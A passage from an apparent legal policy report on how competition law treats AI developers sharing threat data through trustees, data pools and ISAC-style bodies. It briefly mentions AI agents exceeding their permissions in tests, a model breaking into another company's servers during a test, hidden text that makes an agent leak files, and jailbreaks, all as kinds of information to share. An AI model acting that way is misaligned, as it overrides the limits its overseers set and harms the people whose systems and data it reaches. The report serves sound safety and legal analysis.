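The Guidelines call a trustee independent but provide no test of independence. *VM Remonts* offers a partial substitute, although the Court was deciding when a client is responsible for a contractor, not who makes a good trustee. Wolters Kluwer's *Liability for anti-competitive behaviour by your employees and outside contractors* explains that a supposedly independent provider may be acting under its client's direction or control. The signs include little autonomy and special legal or economic links to the client. They are a reasonable starting point for assessing a trustee.

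A body that its members fund and govern is poorly suited to be an independent trustee. If developers pay its budget, appoint its board and can replace its director, they have the means and the motive to influence how it edits a report. With six members, perhaps no single developer controls the body, but together they still can. Steptoe advises trade associations not to require sensitive information from their members or become a conduit for it. In the medical example, an industry association runs the project, but the European Commission says that only the consultant would receive the sensitive data.

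The Frontier Model Forum is funded by industry and would therefore be a better organiser than trustee. It could agree the format of reports and hire a separate trustee to read them. To act as trustee itself, it would need at least a separate unit with its own staff, several years of guaranteed funding, and a rule that no member could see or discuss another's report. Staff on loan from a member should not work in that unit.

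A commercial security firm is easier to separate from the developers' management, and it probably has analysts on duty at night. But its other business can create conflicts of interest. One developer may be among its largest customers or own shares in it, and some large developers sell competing security services. The firm might also want to turn the reports into a product. The developers could require it to disclose what share of its revenue comes from each of them and forbid it to reuse the data. It should also avoid analysing one developer's reports with a model that runs on another's servers, an easy mistake now that so much security work relies on AI.

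A public institute has the best claim to independence, since it has no products to sell and no shareholders. NASA and MITRE, an American non-profit, have received incident reports as neutral parties for similar reasons. But developers may tell a public institute less if they expect it to pass their reports to a regulator, or if the public can request its documents. An institute that relies on developers for early access to their models may also hesitate to annoy them. Its public status would not protect the developers if it passed one rival's launch date to another. Of the three, it is the most convincing trustee under competition law, provided the law or a binding agreement keeps the reports away from enforcement staff. Without that protection, a commercial firm with few ties to the developers might receive more candid reports.

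### The trustee's mandate

Whoever does the job needs a written mandate. To avoid the problems in these cases, it should contain at least the following terms:

- **Purpose:** The trustee collects only what it needs to detect attacks or prevent safety failures. Prices, customer lists and release plans are excluded.
- **Release:** The mandate lists what each recipient may see. The trustee withholds everything else, even if the sender would be happy to share it.
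- **Stray information:** If a report contains a launch date, the trustee removes it, objects in writing and records the objection. If a message suggests that developers are coordinating their products, the trustee suspends the exchange and takes independent legal advice on reporting it to a competition authority.
- **No mediation:** The trustee doesn't propose a common response, settle disagreements about safeguards, or tell one developer how another has reacted. AC-Treuhand did much more than pass on data, and this term keeps a trustee away from that role.
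- **Independence:** Developers can't give instructions about individual reports. They can dismiss the trustee only for a serious breach, and its fee doesn't depend on how much it releases.
- **Inspection:** An outside auditor checks a sample of what the trustee received against what it released.

The mandate protects the trustee only if the trustee follows it. AC-Treuhand's service contracts were formally separate from the producers' cartel, but the Court of Justice looked at what the firm had actually done. Developers also have to watch how the trustee behaves. If A discovers that the trustee has passed on a release date, A can plausibly say that it didn't foresee the leak, but if it keeps sending release dates, the next leak will be much harder to explain.

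## Data pools and the developers left outside

Developers that share data regularly may prefer to keep it in one place instead of sending each report to a trustee or a rival's clean team. A data pool is a shared database that several competitors contribute to and draw from. Article 101 applies to it as it does to any other exchange. A pool can reveal too much to its members and can also put other firms at a disadvantage.

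### What each participant may see

In paragraph 408 of the Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission says participants in a data pool should in principle see only their own information and the final, aggregated information of the others. Whoever manages the pool should collect only the information needed for the pool's legitimate purpose. The Commission also suggests technical measures to stop participants from extracting one another's sensitive data, and says a trustee can run the pool.

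The rule suits incident statistics. Suppose each developer counts how often its agents exceeded their permissions in tests last quarter and sorts the cases by cause. Each gets back its own figures and the total. One developer might find that badly written permissions caused half of its cases but only a fifth of the industry's, and it can fix those permissions without knowing which developers had the other cases. With so few developers, it is still hard to hide who contributed what, but the participants can learn what they wanted to know from the total.

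Live threat indicators are different because recipients cannot use a total to block a threat. Taken literally, the rule would forbid sharing these indicators, which is the main purpose of a threat pool.

The rule probably shouldn't be taken that literally. The words "in principle" leave room for exceptions, and the rule is one of several precautions for firms that exchange commercially sensitive information. An attacker's address usually isn't commercially sensitive. The Guidelines also cite a Spanish and an Irish pool that held individual records. Those records described borrowers and insurance claimants, not the commercial plans of the banks and insurers that supplied them. For threat data, it therefore seems more useful to ask whether a record describes an outsider or the developer that contributed it.

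Developers can also query a pool without being able to browse it. A developer could submit a hash of a suspicious address and learn that two other developers had reported the same one, but not which two. This method finds only exact matches, so it will miss a jailbreak if the attacker changes one word. The operator also learns from the queries which developers are under attack, so there is good reason to have a trustee run the pool.

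### Asnef-Equifax and the Spanish credit register

The leading judgment on access to a data pool is the European Court of Justice's *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006). In 1998 Asnef-Equifax, a company linked to Spain's national association of financial institutions, asked for permission to run a register of borrowers. The register would record negative information, such as missed payments, and more neutral facts, such as outstanding balances and collateral, so that a bank could check an applicant's history with other lenders.

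Spain's competition tribunal authorised the register for five years, against the advice of the country's competition service. It required that every financial institution be able to use the register on equal terms for a fee, and that the register not disclose information about the lenders. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, persuaded a court to annul the authorisation. Ausbanc argued that lenders would be sharing business secrets and would all react to an applicant in the same way. Spain's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice how to apply what is now Article 101.

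The European Court of Justice held that such a register does not have the object of restricting competition, because its purpose is to tell lenders about borrowers. It also won't, in principle, have that effect if it meets three conditions:

- The market is not highly concentrated.
- Users can't identify the lenders behind the records.
- The terms of access and use don't discriminate, in law or in fact.

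The Court was concerned about access because a lender shut out of the register would know less about its applicants' risks, and newcomers would find it harder to enter the market. An open register could make entry easier. When other banks can see customers' repayment history, an established bank has less of an information advantage, and its customers can switch more easily.

AI developers can use much of this reasoning. A threat pool reduces uncertainty about attackers, much as the register reduced uncertainty about borrowers, and neither has to reveal a rival's plans. An open pool could also give a start-up, in its first week, warnings that a large developer took years to collect.

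But the Spanish court had described the credit market as fragmented, and the market for the most capable AI models is not. A pool of the largest developers would probably fail the first condition. The pool could still be lawful, but the developers could not rely on the judgment's general reassurance and would have to assess the pool's actual and likely effects. Hiding contributors' identities and admitting outside developers would then matter more.

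### Insurance Ireland and the claims database

Insurance Ireland, an association of insurers, runs Insurance Link, a claims database that insurers use to detect fraud and check what customers tell them. Officials carried out unannounced inspections in July 2017, and the Commission opened formal proceedings in May 2019. According to Herbert Smith Freehills' *The next step in the battle for data*, the Commission wanted to know whether the association had unfairly kept newcomers out, and did not seem concerned about the sharing itself, which it said probably helped competition and consumers.

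The European Commission's *Komunikat Komisji opublikowany na podstawie art. 27 ust. 4 rozporządzenia Rady* (2022), the Polish text of a notice in the Official Journal, sets out the Commission's preliminary view that Insurance Ireland had tied database access to membership since at least 2009 and had applied unclear membership criteria arbitrarily. In its view, Insurance Ireland had also delayed some applications for long periods and at times excluded whole categories of firms, including insurers that served Ireland from other EU countries. Some firms had been given access to the database but were refused the function for requesting more details about a claim, or had to wait for it.

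The Commission thought this affected outsiders' costs, service and prices. Participants in the exchange accounted for 98% of the market, so a newcomer could hardly get comparable data elsewhere. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the way the association ran the database made it "very difficult, if not impossible" to enter the market competitively, as Business Post's *Insurance probe finds lobby group made it ‘difficult, if not impossible’* reports.

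Insurance Ireland disagreed with the assessment but offered commitments, and on 30 June 2022 the Commission made a revised version binding for ten years. The Commission's press release, *Antitrust*, lists the main changes. Insurers no longer have to join the association to use the database. An operationally independent officer handles applications, and a firm the association rejects can appeal to an independent committee. Fees depend on costs and use.

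Under the offer described in the earlier notice, the officer would have 20 working days to decide, and the appeal committee would include people nominated by Ireland's finance ministry and by an association of small businesses. Insurance Ireland also agreed to drop two membership rules, one that required applicants to have traded for at least a year and another that required associate members to find a sponsor among existing full members. Both rules favour firms that are already in the market, though they could sound like reasonable checks on quality.

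The case is weaker authority than *Asnef-Equifax* because the Commission closed it without finding an infringement, and no court tested the Commission's theory. It is still a good guide to what the Commission would want from an AI threat pool. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Accepted commitments by Insurance Ireland regarding access conditions to data pooling system*, the Commission could fine the association up to 10% of its turnover for breaking the commitments, without having to prove a breach of competition law.

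Insurance Link's rule that users report every claim would transfer badly to AI. Insurance Ireland's *InsuranceLink Terms of Access Agreement* (2022) requires them to report each claim when a customer makes it, honest or not, presumably because a fraudster may have made a similar claim elsewhere. A distillation campaign can likewise be spread over several providers. But if developers uploaded every customer's usage, the pool would contain their customer lists, and it would be hard to argue that they needed to collect all of that. They could limit the pool to accounts that at least one of them already suspects, but they would then miss campaigns spread so thinly that no developer suspects anything.

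### The access standard

The European Commission now says in the Guidelines that "fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory" access criteria may alleviate competition concerns about a shared database. The operator may charge a fee if it is fair, transparent and non-discriminatory, and may require newcomers to contribute data. But even a well-run admissions process doesn't excuse participants that use the pool to exchange launch dates.

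For a threat pool, the standard would mean publishing criteria specific enough for an outsider to check whether an applicant meets them. An auditor can verify that "staff log in with a hardware key, and the company records every download", but "good security" is too vague to check. The founders should also have to meet the same criteria. If applicants need an outside audit and the six largest developers don't, the rule discriminates, even if requiring audits is sensible.

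Fees need similar care. Suppose a pool costs €3 million a year and has six users, one of them a start-up that makes 5% of the queries. The start-up would pay €500,000 under an equal split and €150,000 if fees were based on use. The lower fee is still a lot for a small company but easier to defend.

### Whether a start-up needs the pool

A closed pool shuts competitors out only if they need its data to compete. Irish insurers clearly needed their pool's data, because they used it to set prices. It is less clear that an AI start-up needs pooled threat data, because it can attack its own model to look for weaknesses, buy information from a security company, and read what the large developers publish. It may also face fewer attackers, although some attackers blocked by the pool's members may try a less protected model next.

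An authority could settle much of this with evidence on how long members have an indicator before it becomes public and how many successful attacks on non-members the pool could have prevented. It should also look at what customers ask for, because if banks start refusing to buy models from developers outside the pool, access matters for competition even if the data turns out to have little use.

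The European Commission warns that discriminatory terms of access to a data pool may stop third parties in neighbouring markets from spotting trends for new products. For instance, a company that sells filters for AI models might never learn about the attacks its customers most need to block, while a large developer in the pool sells a competing filter.

### Who can join now

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place to start a pool, but Just Security notes that its members include no start-ups or smaller companies, and that SpaceXAI doesn't belong either. Just Security doesn't say whether any of them applied. This matters because a company that the Forum rejected has a stronger complaint than one that chose not to join.

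The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria would be a poor test for admission to a threat pool. Google's 2023 launch announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, limited membership to organizations that developed and deployed models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Read strictly, that excluded any developer still catching up. As of September 2024, the Forum's *Membership* called for evidence that a firm could develop or deploy frontier models at scale, along with a track record of safety and a willingness to contribute to the Forum's mission.

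These may be reasonable criteria for a body that writes best practices. But scale is the wrong test for access to warnings, because a small company can keep a secret and may be exposed to the same jailbreak. A required track record could have the same effect as the Irish rule on a year's trading. The simplest solution is to separate access to the data from membership of the association, as Insurance Ireland agreed to do. The Forum's planned pilot with non-members could be a step in that direction, but the Forum intends to start with other frontier developers, so the smallest firms may wait longest.

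Open-weight developers let anyone download and run their models. Once a model is on somebody else's computer, its developer can't see who uses it or block an account, and users can cheaply train away its refusals. Lists of attacker accounts are therefore useful to the developer mainly if it also hosts the model. Shared jailbreaks may still help it test the next version, and information about a dangerous capability could affect whether it releases the weights.

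A duty to contribute could exclude these developers by accident. If every user had to supply 100 new indicators a month, a developer that hosts its model for millions of customers might do that automatically, while an open-weight developer would see too little traffic to find them. The rule would be the same for everyone on paper, but the European Court of Justice also asked about discrimination in practice. Requiring each user to report whatever relevant threats it finds would be fairer.

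Open-source developers have raised a related complaint about government. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies had read the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models, while open-source developers largely missed out on the preview. This isn't an Article 101 case because a government decided who saw the document, but it could be one if the large developers made a similar decision about who could access their own data pool.

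### Keeping out a firm that would leak

Security is a serious reason to keep a pool small, because each new member could leak a working jailbreak. If, hypothetically, each member had an independent 2% chance of a leak each year, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with six members and about 70% with 60. An attacker might even set up a company to apply for membership. Developers that don't trust the other members will also share less, which makes the pool less useful for everybody, including the newcomers.

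Insurance Ireland limits use of its data pool to fraud prevention and checking customers' information, lets only named staff log in, and forbids users to redistribute the data or build commercial databases from it. Independent auditors can inspect a user with seven business days' notice, at most once every six months. A threat pool could adopt most of these terms and refuse a firm that won't accept them or can't show that it can follow them. It wouldn't need secret criteria or a veto for existing members.

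It would need a faster way to suspend users, though. Insurance Ireland can cut off a user for a breach only if the user fails to fix it within 14 days of written notice. That may be fast enough for an unpaid bill, but a company that is leaking jailbreaks could do a lot of harm in 14 days. The operator could suspend access immediately and have an independent person review the decision within, say, two working days.

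A pool can fairly exclude firms for past conduct if it defines that conduct narrowly. For example, it could turn away a firm that leaked shared data last year or used false identities to distil a contributor's model. The accuser shouldn't decide whether the accusation is true. Excluding every company from a particular country would be simpler, but it would treat firms that have never misused anything the same as firms that have. Where sanctions or export controls forbid a transfer, the pool should cite the specific legal rule and restrict no more than that rule requires.

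Tiered access deals with many of the remaining cases. A company that passes an identity check and signs a confidentiality agreement could receive network addresses, jailbreaks that the affected developers have already fixed, and edited lessons from incidents. Working jailbreaks and details of dangerous capabilities would go only to companies that have audited storage and name the people who will read the material. Any company could move to the higher tier by meeting its published requirements.

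Tiers can also exclude firms in practice. In Ireland, the Commission complained in part that some firms got the database without its most useful function. If lower-tier members keep receiving warnings after the attacks are over, the pool isn't really open to them. When a live attack affects a lower-tier company's model, the operator should be able to send that company the warning at once, without giving it access to the rest of the upper tier's data.

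### Distillation as theft and as competition

Distillation is the hardest case, because the suspected attacker is often a competitor. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) describes concern in the American industry and government that foreign firms use distillation to train cheaper, faster alternatives. Customers may welcome a cheaper model even if a security team sees the way it was trained as theft.

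Suppose one organisation opens 400 accounts with developer A, 300 with B and 500 with C, all under false names. A pool could show that the same payment details connect all 1,200 accounts. On this reading, the pool is a fraud database that protects the developers' investment. It may also protect the public, because safeguards don't reliably survive when somebody copies a model's abilities into an open-weight one. The judgment on the Spanish register also supports sharing this data. Ausbanc had suggested that lenders would all refuse the same borrowers, but the European Court of Justice replied that nobody could infer a boycott from the exchange of information alone, since each lender would still make its own decision.

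Suppose a start-up opens one account with each developer in its own name, pays its bills, and uses some of the answers to train a small customer-service model. The developers' terms may forbid this, but the start-up has deceived nobody and its model is not dangerous. If A reports it to the pool and B and C close its accounts, the three largest suppliers have together cut off a cheaper rival. An agreement to do so would be a collective boycott, which competition authorities usually treat as a restriction by object.

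The comparison with borrowers is weakest here. A bank makes money by lending to someone who will repay, so it has a reason to ignore a bad tip from a competitor. A developer that cuts off a wrongly accused rival loses one customer's fees but weakens a competitor. The developers also write the terms of service that define the offence, so a breach of those terms doesn't prove a security threat.

The same evidence can support both readings. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. A shorter lead gives national security officials less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities in the wrong hands, but for a competition authority it also means that customers get an alternative up to a year sooner.

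An authority would have to look at how the pool works in practice.

| Fact to check | Consistent with protection | Consistent with exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Why an account enters the pool | False identities or coordinated accounts | The customer builds a competing model |
| What developers share | Technical traces | Company names, with remarks about prices or products |
| How recipients respond | They check their own records and sometimes disagree | They close any account that another developer names |
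| Who appears in the pool | Anyone who meets the definition, including a member | Only outsiders |
| What a customer can do about a mistake | Ask an independent person to review the entry | Nothing |

Internal emails would probably also be important evidence. No single fact is decisive, since three developers with the same good evidence may properly reach the same decision. How the pool treats its members is perhaps the most revealing fact, because a pool that ignores distillation by its own members is hard to explain as a security measure. The right to a review has a precedent in the Spanish register, where borrowers could check and correct their records. Notifying a distiller would reveal that somebody had detected it, so the pool could delay the notice until a developer has closed the account.

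If the pool does restrict competition, the developers would have to rely on Article 101(3). The European Court of Justice accepted that not every consumer has to benefit, as long as the overall effect on consumers in the relevant markets is favourable. That could be difficult to show for distillation, because customers lose out if cheaper models disappear, while many of the people protected from an unsafe copy aren't customers.

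A pool of suspicious accounts may not stop the most determined copiers. Martindale suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to block, but that buying conversations from third parties is much harder to catch. To trace those sales, developers would have to share information about resellers and ordinary business customers, many of which have done nothing wrong. That would make the pool much more like an exchange of customer lists.

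## Cybersecurity information-sharing bodies as a precedent

Banks, hospitals and power companies also need to warn their competitors about attackers. Many do so through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), which collects threat reports from firms in one sector and sends alerts back to them. The American ISACs grew out of a 1998 presidential directive that encouraged critical industries to set them up. They are an obvious model for AI developers, but US law gives this kind of sharing an antitrust exemption that has no equivalent in EU law.

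### From a member's report to an alert

FS-ISAC, founded in 1999 for the financial sector, is one of the largest information-sharing bodies. It is a non-profit funded mainly by its members. It has reported about 5,000 member firms in some 75 countries, with combined assets of around $100 trillion.

A bank that finds a fake copy of its login page might send FS-ISAC the page's address and a hash of the malware the page installs. The bank can use a secure portal or an automated feed, and it can remain anonymous. FS-ISAC's analysts check the report, compare it with others and add advice on how to respond. The other members then receive an alert, and their security software can often load the address and hash directly. Members also get warnings from governments and can talk to one another on calls and in chat groups.

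The US government also runs an automated exchange. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. Indicators then pass between machines in real time, although most of them come from government agencies. Automation also has an advantage under competition law, because a form with fixed fields for an address and a hash leaves little room for remarks about upcoming product launches, unlike a chat group.

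An anonymous report to FS-ISAC could have come from any of thousands of firms, so anonymity works better there than it would among six AI developers.

### Handling labels

The sender also decides how widely a warning may be shared. FS-ISAC and many similar bodies use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. The current version dates from 2022.

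| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

A developer could send a working jailbreak as AMBER+STRICT and relabel it GREEN once the affected developers have fixed their models. Ordinary AMBER would be risky because it lets recipients share information with their clients, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing services to other AI companies.

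The labels mostly control who sees a warning and do little to limit how recipients use it. A researcher who reads an AMBER+STRICT report about a rival's unreleased model, and later helps decide when to release her own company's model, may not have violated the label's terms. A label therefore can't replace a clean team. The protocol is also only a convention, so a sharing body that wants to enforce it must write it into its membership rules.

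### The American letters and the 2014 statement

In October 2000, the US Justice Department considered this kind of exchange in a business review letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for electricity companies. Such a letter says whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan that a company has described to it. The institute wanted electricity companies to exchange security practices and live information about attacks, and it proposed to bar discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. The department said it did not intend to challenge the plan, and that cheaper security could benefit consumers.

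The ban on discussing future products would be the hardest rule for AI developers to adopt because, unlike an electricity company describing an attack on its control room, they may have to mention products they plan to sell when they describe an incident.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission took the same view in a joint statement on 10 April 2014, which also acknowledged that legal advice had made some companies hesitate to share. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock* (2014) quotes their conclusion that "properly designed" sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, this is because threat information is highly technical, and so very different from information on current and future prices or output, and because sharing it reduces costs, which benefits consumers. Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust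 Policy Statement* (2014) explains that competitors still need safeguards that limit the exchange of competitively sensitive information.

In October 2014 the department issued another favourable letter, about TruSTAR, a platform on which companies would report attacks anonymously and work on fixes together. The applicant was a commercial security company, so the letter is a helpful precedent for developers that want to hire an outside trustee.

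Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) doubted that the statement would lead to much more sharing, because it provided neither liability protection nor a safe harbour. The statement gave the views of two federal agencies and, as Just Security points out, could not protect companies from private plaintiffs or from claims under state law.

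### The exemption of 2015 and its limits

Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which took effect on 18 December 2015, private entities do not violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another to prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. This exemption appears in the U.S. Code under *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. The Act's definition of "antitrust laws" includes state antitrust law that is consistent with the federal rules, according to the copy on CustomsMobile.

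In return, companies must remove personal information they know to be unrelated to the threat before they share an indicator. Anyone who receives an indicator must obey lawful restrictions the sender has placed on its use or onward sharing, which gives the sender's handling label some legal force in the United States.

The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* sets out the exemption's limits. The Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation or boycotts. It also does not permit competitors to exchange price or cost information, customer lists, or information about future competitive planning.

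Congress therefore left out of the exemption much of what the European Commission also regards as sensitive, including launch dates and, quite possibly, lists of paying customers suspected of distillation. The exemption covers assistance as well as information, but a joint decision to cut off a start-up might still fall outside it as a boycott.

The two systems differ more on access. Under the 2015 Act, sharing an indicator with one firm gives no other firm a right to similar information, so six developers could keep a pool of indicators to themselves without losing the exemption on that ground. In the EU, the same closed pool could raise the foreclosure concerns that led to the Insurance Ireland case. The exemption would not help there, because it applies only to American antitrust law.

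According to Just Security, the Act may not have much changed what antitrust law allows, but it made the limits far clearer. That seems right for the sharing of ordinary threat indicators, which the agencies had already said they were unlikely to challenge.

### Whether the Act is in force

The Act is in force in early December 2026, but it is due to expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It has had an unsettled year:

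- **30 September 2025:** The original ten-year term ended, and the Act lapsed as the federal government shut down.
- **12 November 2025:** Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported.
- **3 February 2026:** After another short gap, President Trump signed a renewal through 30 September. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that it applied retroactively from the original expiry.
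- **September 2026:** A stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

A longer renewal depends on the annual defence bill. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version contains a ten-year extension and the Senate version doesn't. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked negotiators to include the extension, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible and will support a long renewal only with a provision on free speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) also reports. Paul objects to past work by the government's Cybersecurity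 and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has little to do with antitrust.

If the Act lapses, companies keep its protection for what they shared while it was in force. The effect on later sharing is less clear. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might become less willing to share, and even that the market for some security services might collapse. But Computer Weekly found that the lapse in autumn 2025 seemed to have had limited effect on sharing. That lapse lasted only six weeks, and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that established exchanges don't stop as soon as the exemption does. A new exchange between AI developers might be more likely to stop, because its lawyers would have no history of sharing to reassure them.

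### Whether it reaches AI threats

The Congressional Research Service says the Act does not specifically address AI, and Just Security says it doesn't cover the current risks. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) sees some merit in the argument that the Act's existing wording could cover AI developers sharing relevant research, but thinks Congress should add an express exemption because this is uncertain. The 2026 bill modelled on the Act would create one for certain AI risks.

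The answer probably depends on the type of threat. The U.S. Code (2024) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. An action that only violates a consumer term of service doesn't count. The Code defines a threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify such things as hostile reconnaissance or a method of defeating a security control. According to CustomsMobile, this definition also covers the actual or potential harm from an incident.

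The table applies this wording to six kinds of AI information. A court could read some of them differently.

| Information | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses used in an attempt to steal a model | Very probably | Someone is trying to take confidential information from a computer system |
| Hidden text that makes an AI agent leak a customer's files | Probably | The attack harms the confidentiality of stored information |
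| Traces left by a model that broke into another company's servers during a test | Arguably | The definition refers to an action and doesn't require a human attacker |
| Accounts used for distillation | Doubtful | False identities go beyond a breach of terms, but it is unclear whether copying a model's answers harms the system |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a pathogen | Doubtful | The user may have permission to use the system, and the danger lies outside it |
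| A test result showing that an unreleased model could help to build a weapon | Probably not | Nobody has acted against an information system |

Jailbreaks are the most awkward entry because they are among the things developers most want to share. A developer can argue that a refusal is a security control and that a jailbreak defeats it. The argument is stronger when the jailbreak exposes private data or takes over an agent than when it only produces dangerous text. The 2014 statement may help with jailbreaks that only produce dangerous text, because its reasoning about technical information does not depend on the Act's definitions. But it is only a policy statement, and the agencies wrote it about cybersecurity.

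### NIS2 and the Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU encourages the same kind of sharing in two laws adopted in December 2022. Neither disapplies Article 101.

The NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity duties for firms in important sectors. Article 29 requires member states to ensure that these firms can voluntarily exchange information about threats, near misses, vulnerabilities, indicators of compromise and attackers' methods. The exchange must aim to prevent, detect or deal with incidents, or otherwise improve cybersecurity. Firms share the information within communities of these firms and, where relevant, their suppliers, under arrangements that respect its sensitivity. They must tell the authorities when they join or leave an arrangement.

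The directive's recitals, which explain the reasons for a law but don't create rules, address competition law. Recital 119 says that uncertainty about compatibility with competition and liability rules seems to have held back the sharing of threat information. The American agencies had identified the same fear in 2014, but the EU's legislators responded differently, stating in Recital 120 that sharing arrangements should comply with EU competition rules.

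Article 45 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) permits banks, insurers and other financial firms to exchange threat information within trusted communities to strengthen their resilience. It requires rules of conduct that fully respect business confidentiality, data protection and "guidelines on competition policy". Because the competition condition is in the article itself, not only in a recital, a financial firm that relies on Article 45 has to consider the European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines.

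Even without these references, neither law could have overridden a Treaty rule such as Article 101. Firms also can't claim that the law forced them to share, since both arrangements are voluntary.

The laws can still help firms in a competition case. They show that the EU regards exchanges of indicators and near misses as a legitimate way to improve security, which makes it harder to argue that a well-designed exchange's only plausible purpose is to restrict competition. FS-ISAC has European members, and the Commission has not accused a cybersecurity exchange of breaking Article 101 in any publicly known case. The lack of cases is modest evidence that such exchanges are lawful, because authorities may have had other priorities.

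AI developers get less from DORA and NIS2 than banks do. DORA's sharing article applies to financial firms, so OpenAI can't rely on it merely because banks use its models. NIS2 covers cloud providers, including parts of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it doesn't list AI model development as a sector. Article 29 of NIS2 allows firms outside the directive to join sharing arrangements where relevant. A developer could therefore join an exchange about attacks on cloud systems, but it is less clear that it could join one about a model that gives dangerous answers.

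### The planned AI-ISAC

The United States has planned a dedicated body for AI since July 2025, when President Trump's AI Action Plan told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The body was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency official said the government didn't want to create something too similar to what private companies might already have. OODA Loop's *AI cybersecurity sharing hub under review as policy talks continue* reports that the body had no official launch date. It does not appear to have opened since.

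Some in the industry question whether AI needs a new information-sharing centre. The information technology sector's centre, IT-ISAC, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that existing centres should do the work. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that answer, but using an existing centre would at least avoid the delay of building a new one. It might also bring in more of the companies that use AI models and are the first to see attacks on them.

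The government has meanwhile launched Gold Eagle, a separate clearinghouse managed by the Treasury. It began work in July 2026 and was soon receiving reports of software vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the project uses advanced AI to help find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and that companies take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle mainly uses AI to protect other systems, so a developer with a new jailbreak to report would still need somewhere else to send it.

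Responsibility within the government has also become less clear. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has been absent from public discussion of a new White House group on AI security. Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without the agency.

An official body would not automatically give its members legal protection. The Department of Homeland Security recently replaced an older council for discussions with industry, and Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says the new one lacks the liability protections that had let executives discuss incidents without antitrust exposure. An AI-ISAC could have the same problem if the 2015 Act lapsed or did not cover what its members shared. Its legal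 status in the United States would also not change how Article 101 applies.

### How far the analogy holds

Cybersecurity bodies are a good precedent for sharing information about outside attackers. A developer that reports the network addresses behind an attempted theft does almost exactly what a bank does when it reports a fake login page. Fast alerts, handling labels and automated feeds should work for AI developers with few changes. The Frontier Model Forum says that threat intelligence is more mature in cybersecurity and that AI developers could benefit from that field's expertise.

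The analogy with cybersecurity weakens when a report also describes the sender's product, as a jailbreak report does. A bank that reports a fake login page reveals almost nothing about its mortgage business. American officials were reassured in 2014 because technical threat information was very different from information about prices and output, but among AI developers technical information can itself be commercially sensitive.

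Carmakers have also had an ISAC since 2015, which deals with weaknesses in the vehicles its members make and sell. The Cyber Threat Alliance is an even closer precedent for AI developers, since its members, including Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, sell competing security products and use the alliance's shared threat data to improve them. Each member must contribute a minimum amount of data. They still compete, because they build different products from the data and sell them on their own terms. This suggests that sharing jailbreaks would not end competition on safety, provided that each AI developer decides for itself how to respond.

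Even these bodies usually deal with attackers who don't compete with their members, whereas suspected distillers often do compete with the AI developers sharing data about them. Blocking a suspected distiller could therefore help a developer gain market share, which a bank doesn't do by blocking a thief.

The biggest gap is in sharing what the Frontier Model Forum calls capabilities of concern. If a developer finds in testing that its next model can plan a cyberattack without help, there is no attacker, no address to block and often no flaw to repair. A warning could still help rivals decide what to test for in their own models. But it would describe what a future product can do, a subject the electricity companies promised in 2000 not to discuss and one that Congress's exclusion of future competitive planning could also cover. A sharing body that copied an ISAC's rules word for word would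 therefore have to leave out some of the information AI safety researchers most want to share.

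## Incident reporting in aviation, chemicals and AI law

Airlines and chemical companies share accounts of how their own operations failed, which cybersecurity bodies mostly leave out. The companies or their employees usually send these accounts to a separate body rather than directly to competitors, and that body removes identifying details and passes on the lesson. The law also requires AI developers to report some incidents, but to authorities that have little duty to inform other developers.

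| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives the reports | What rivals don't see | What other firms get | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
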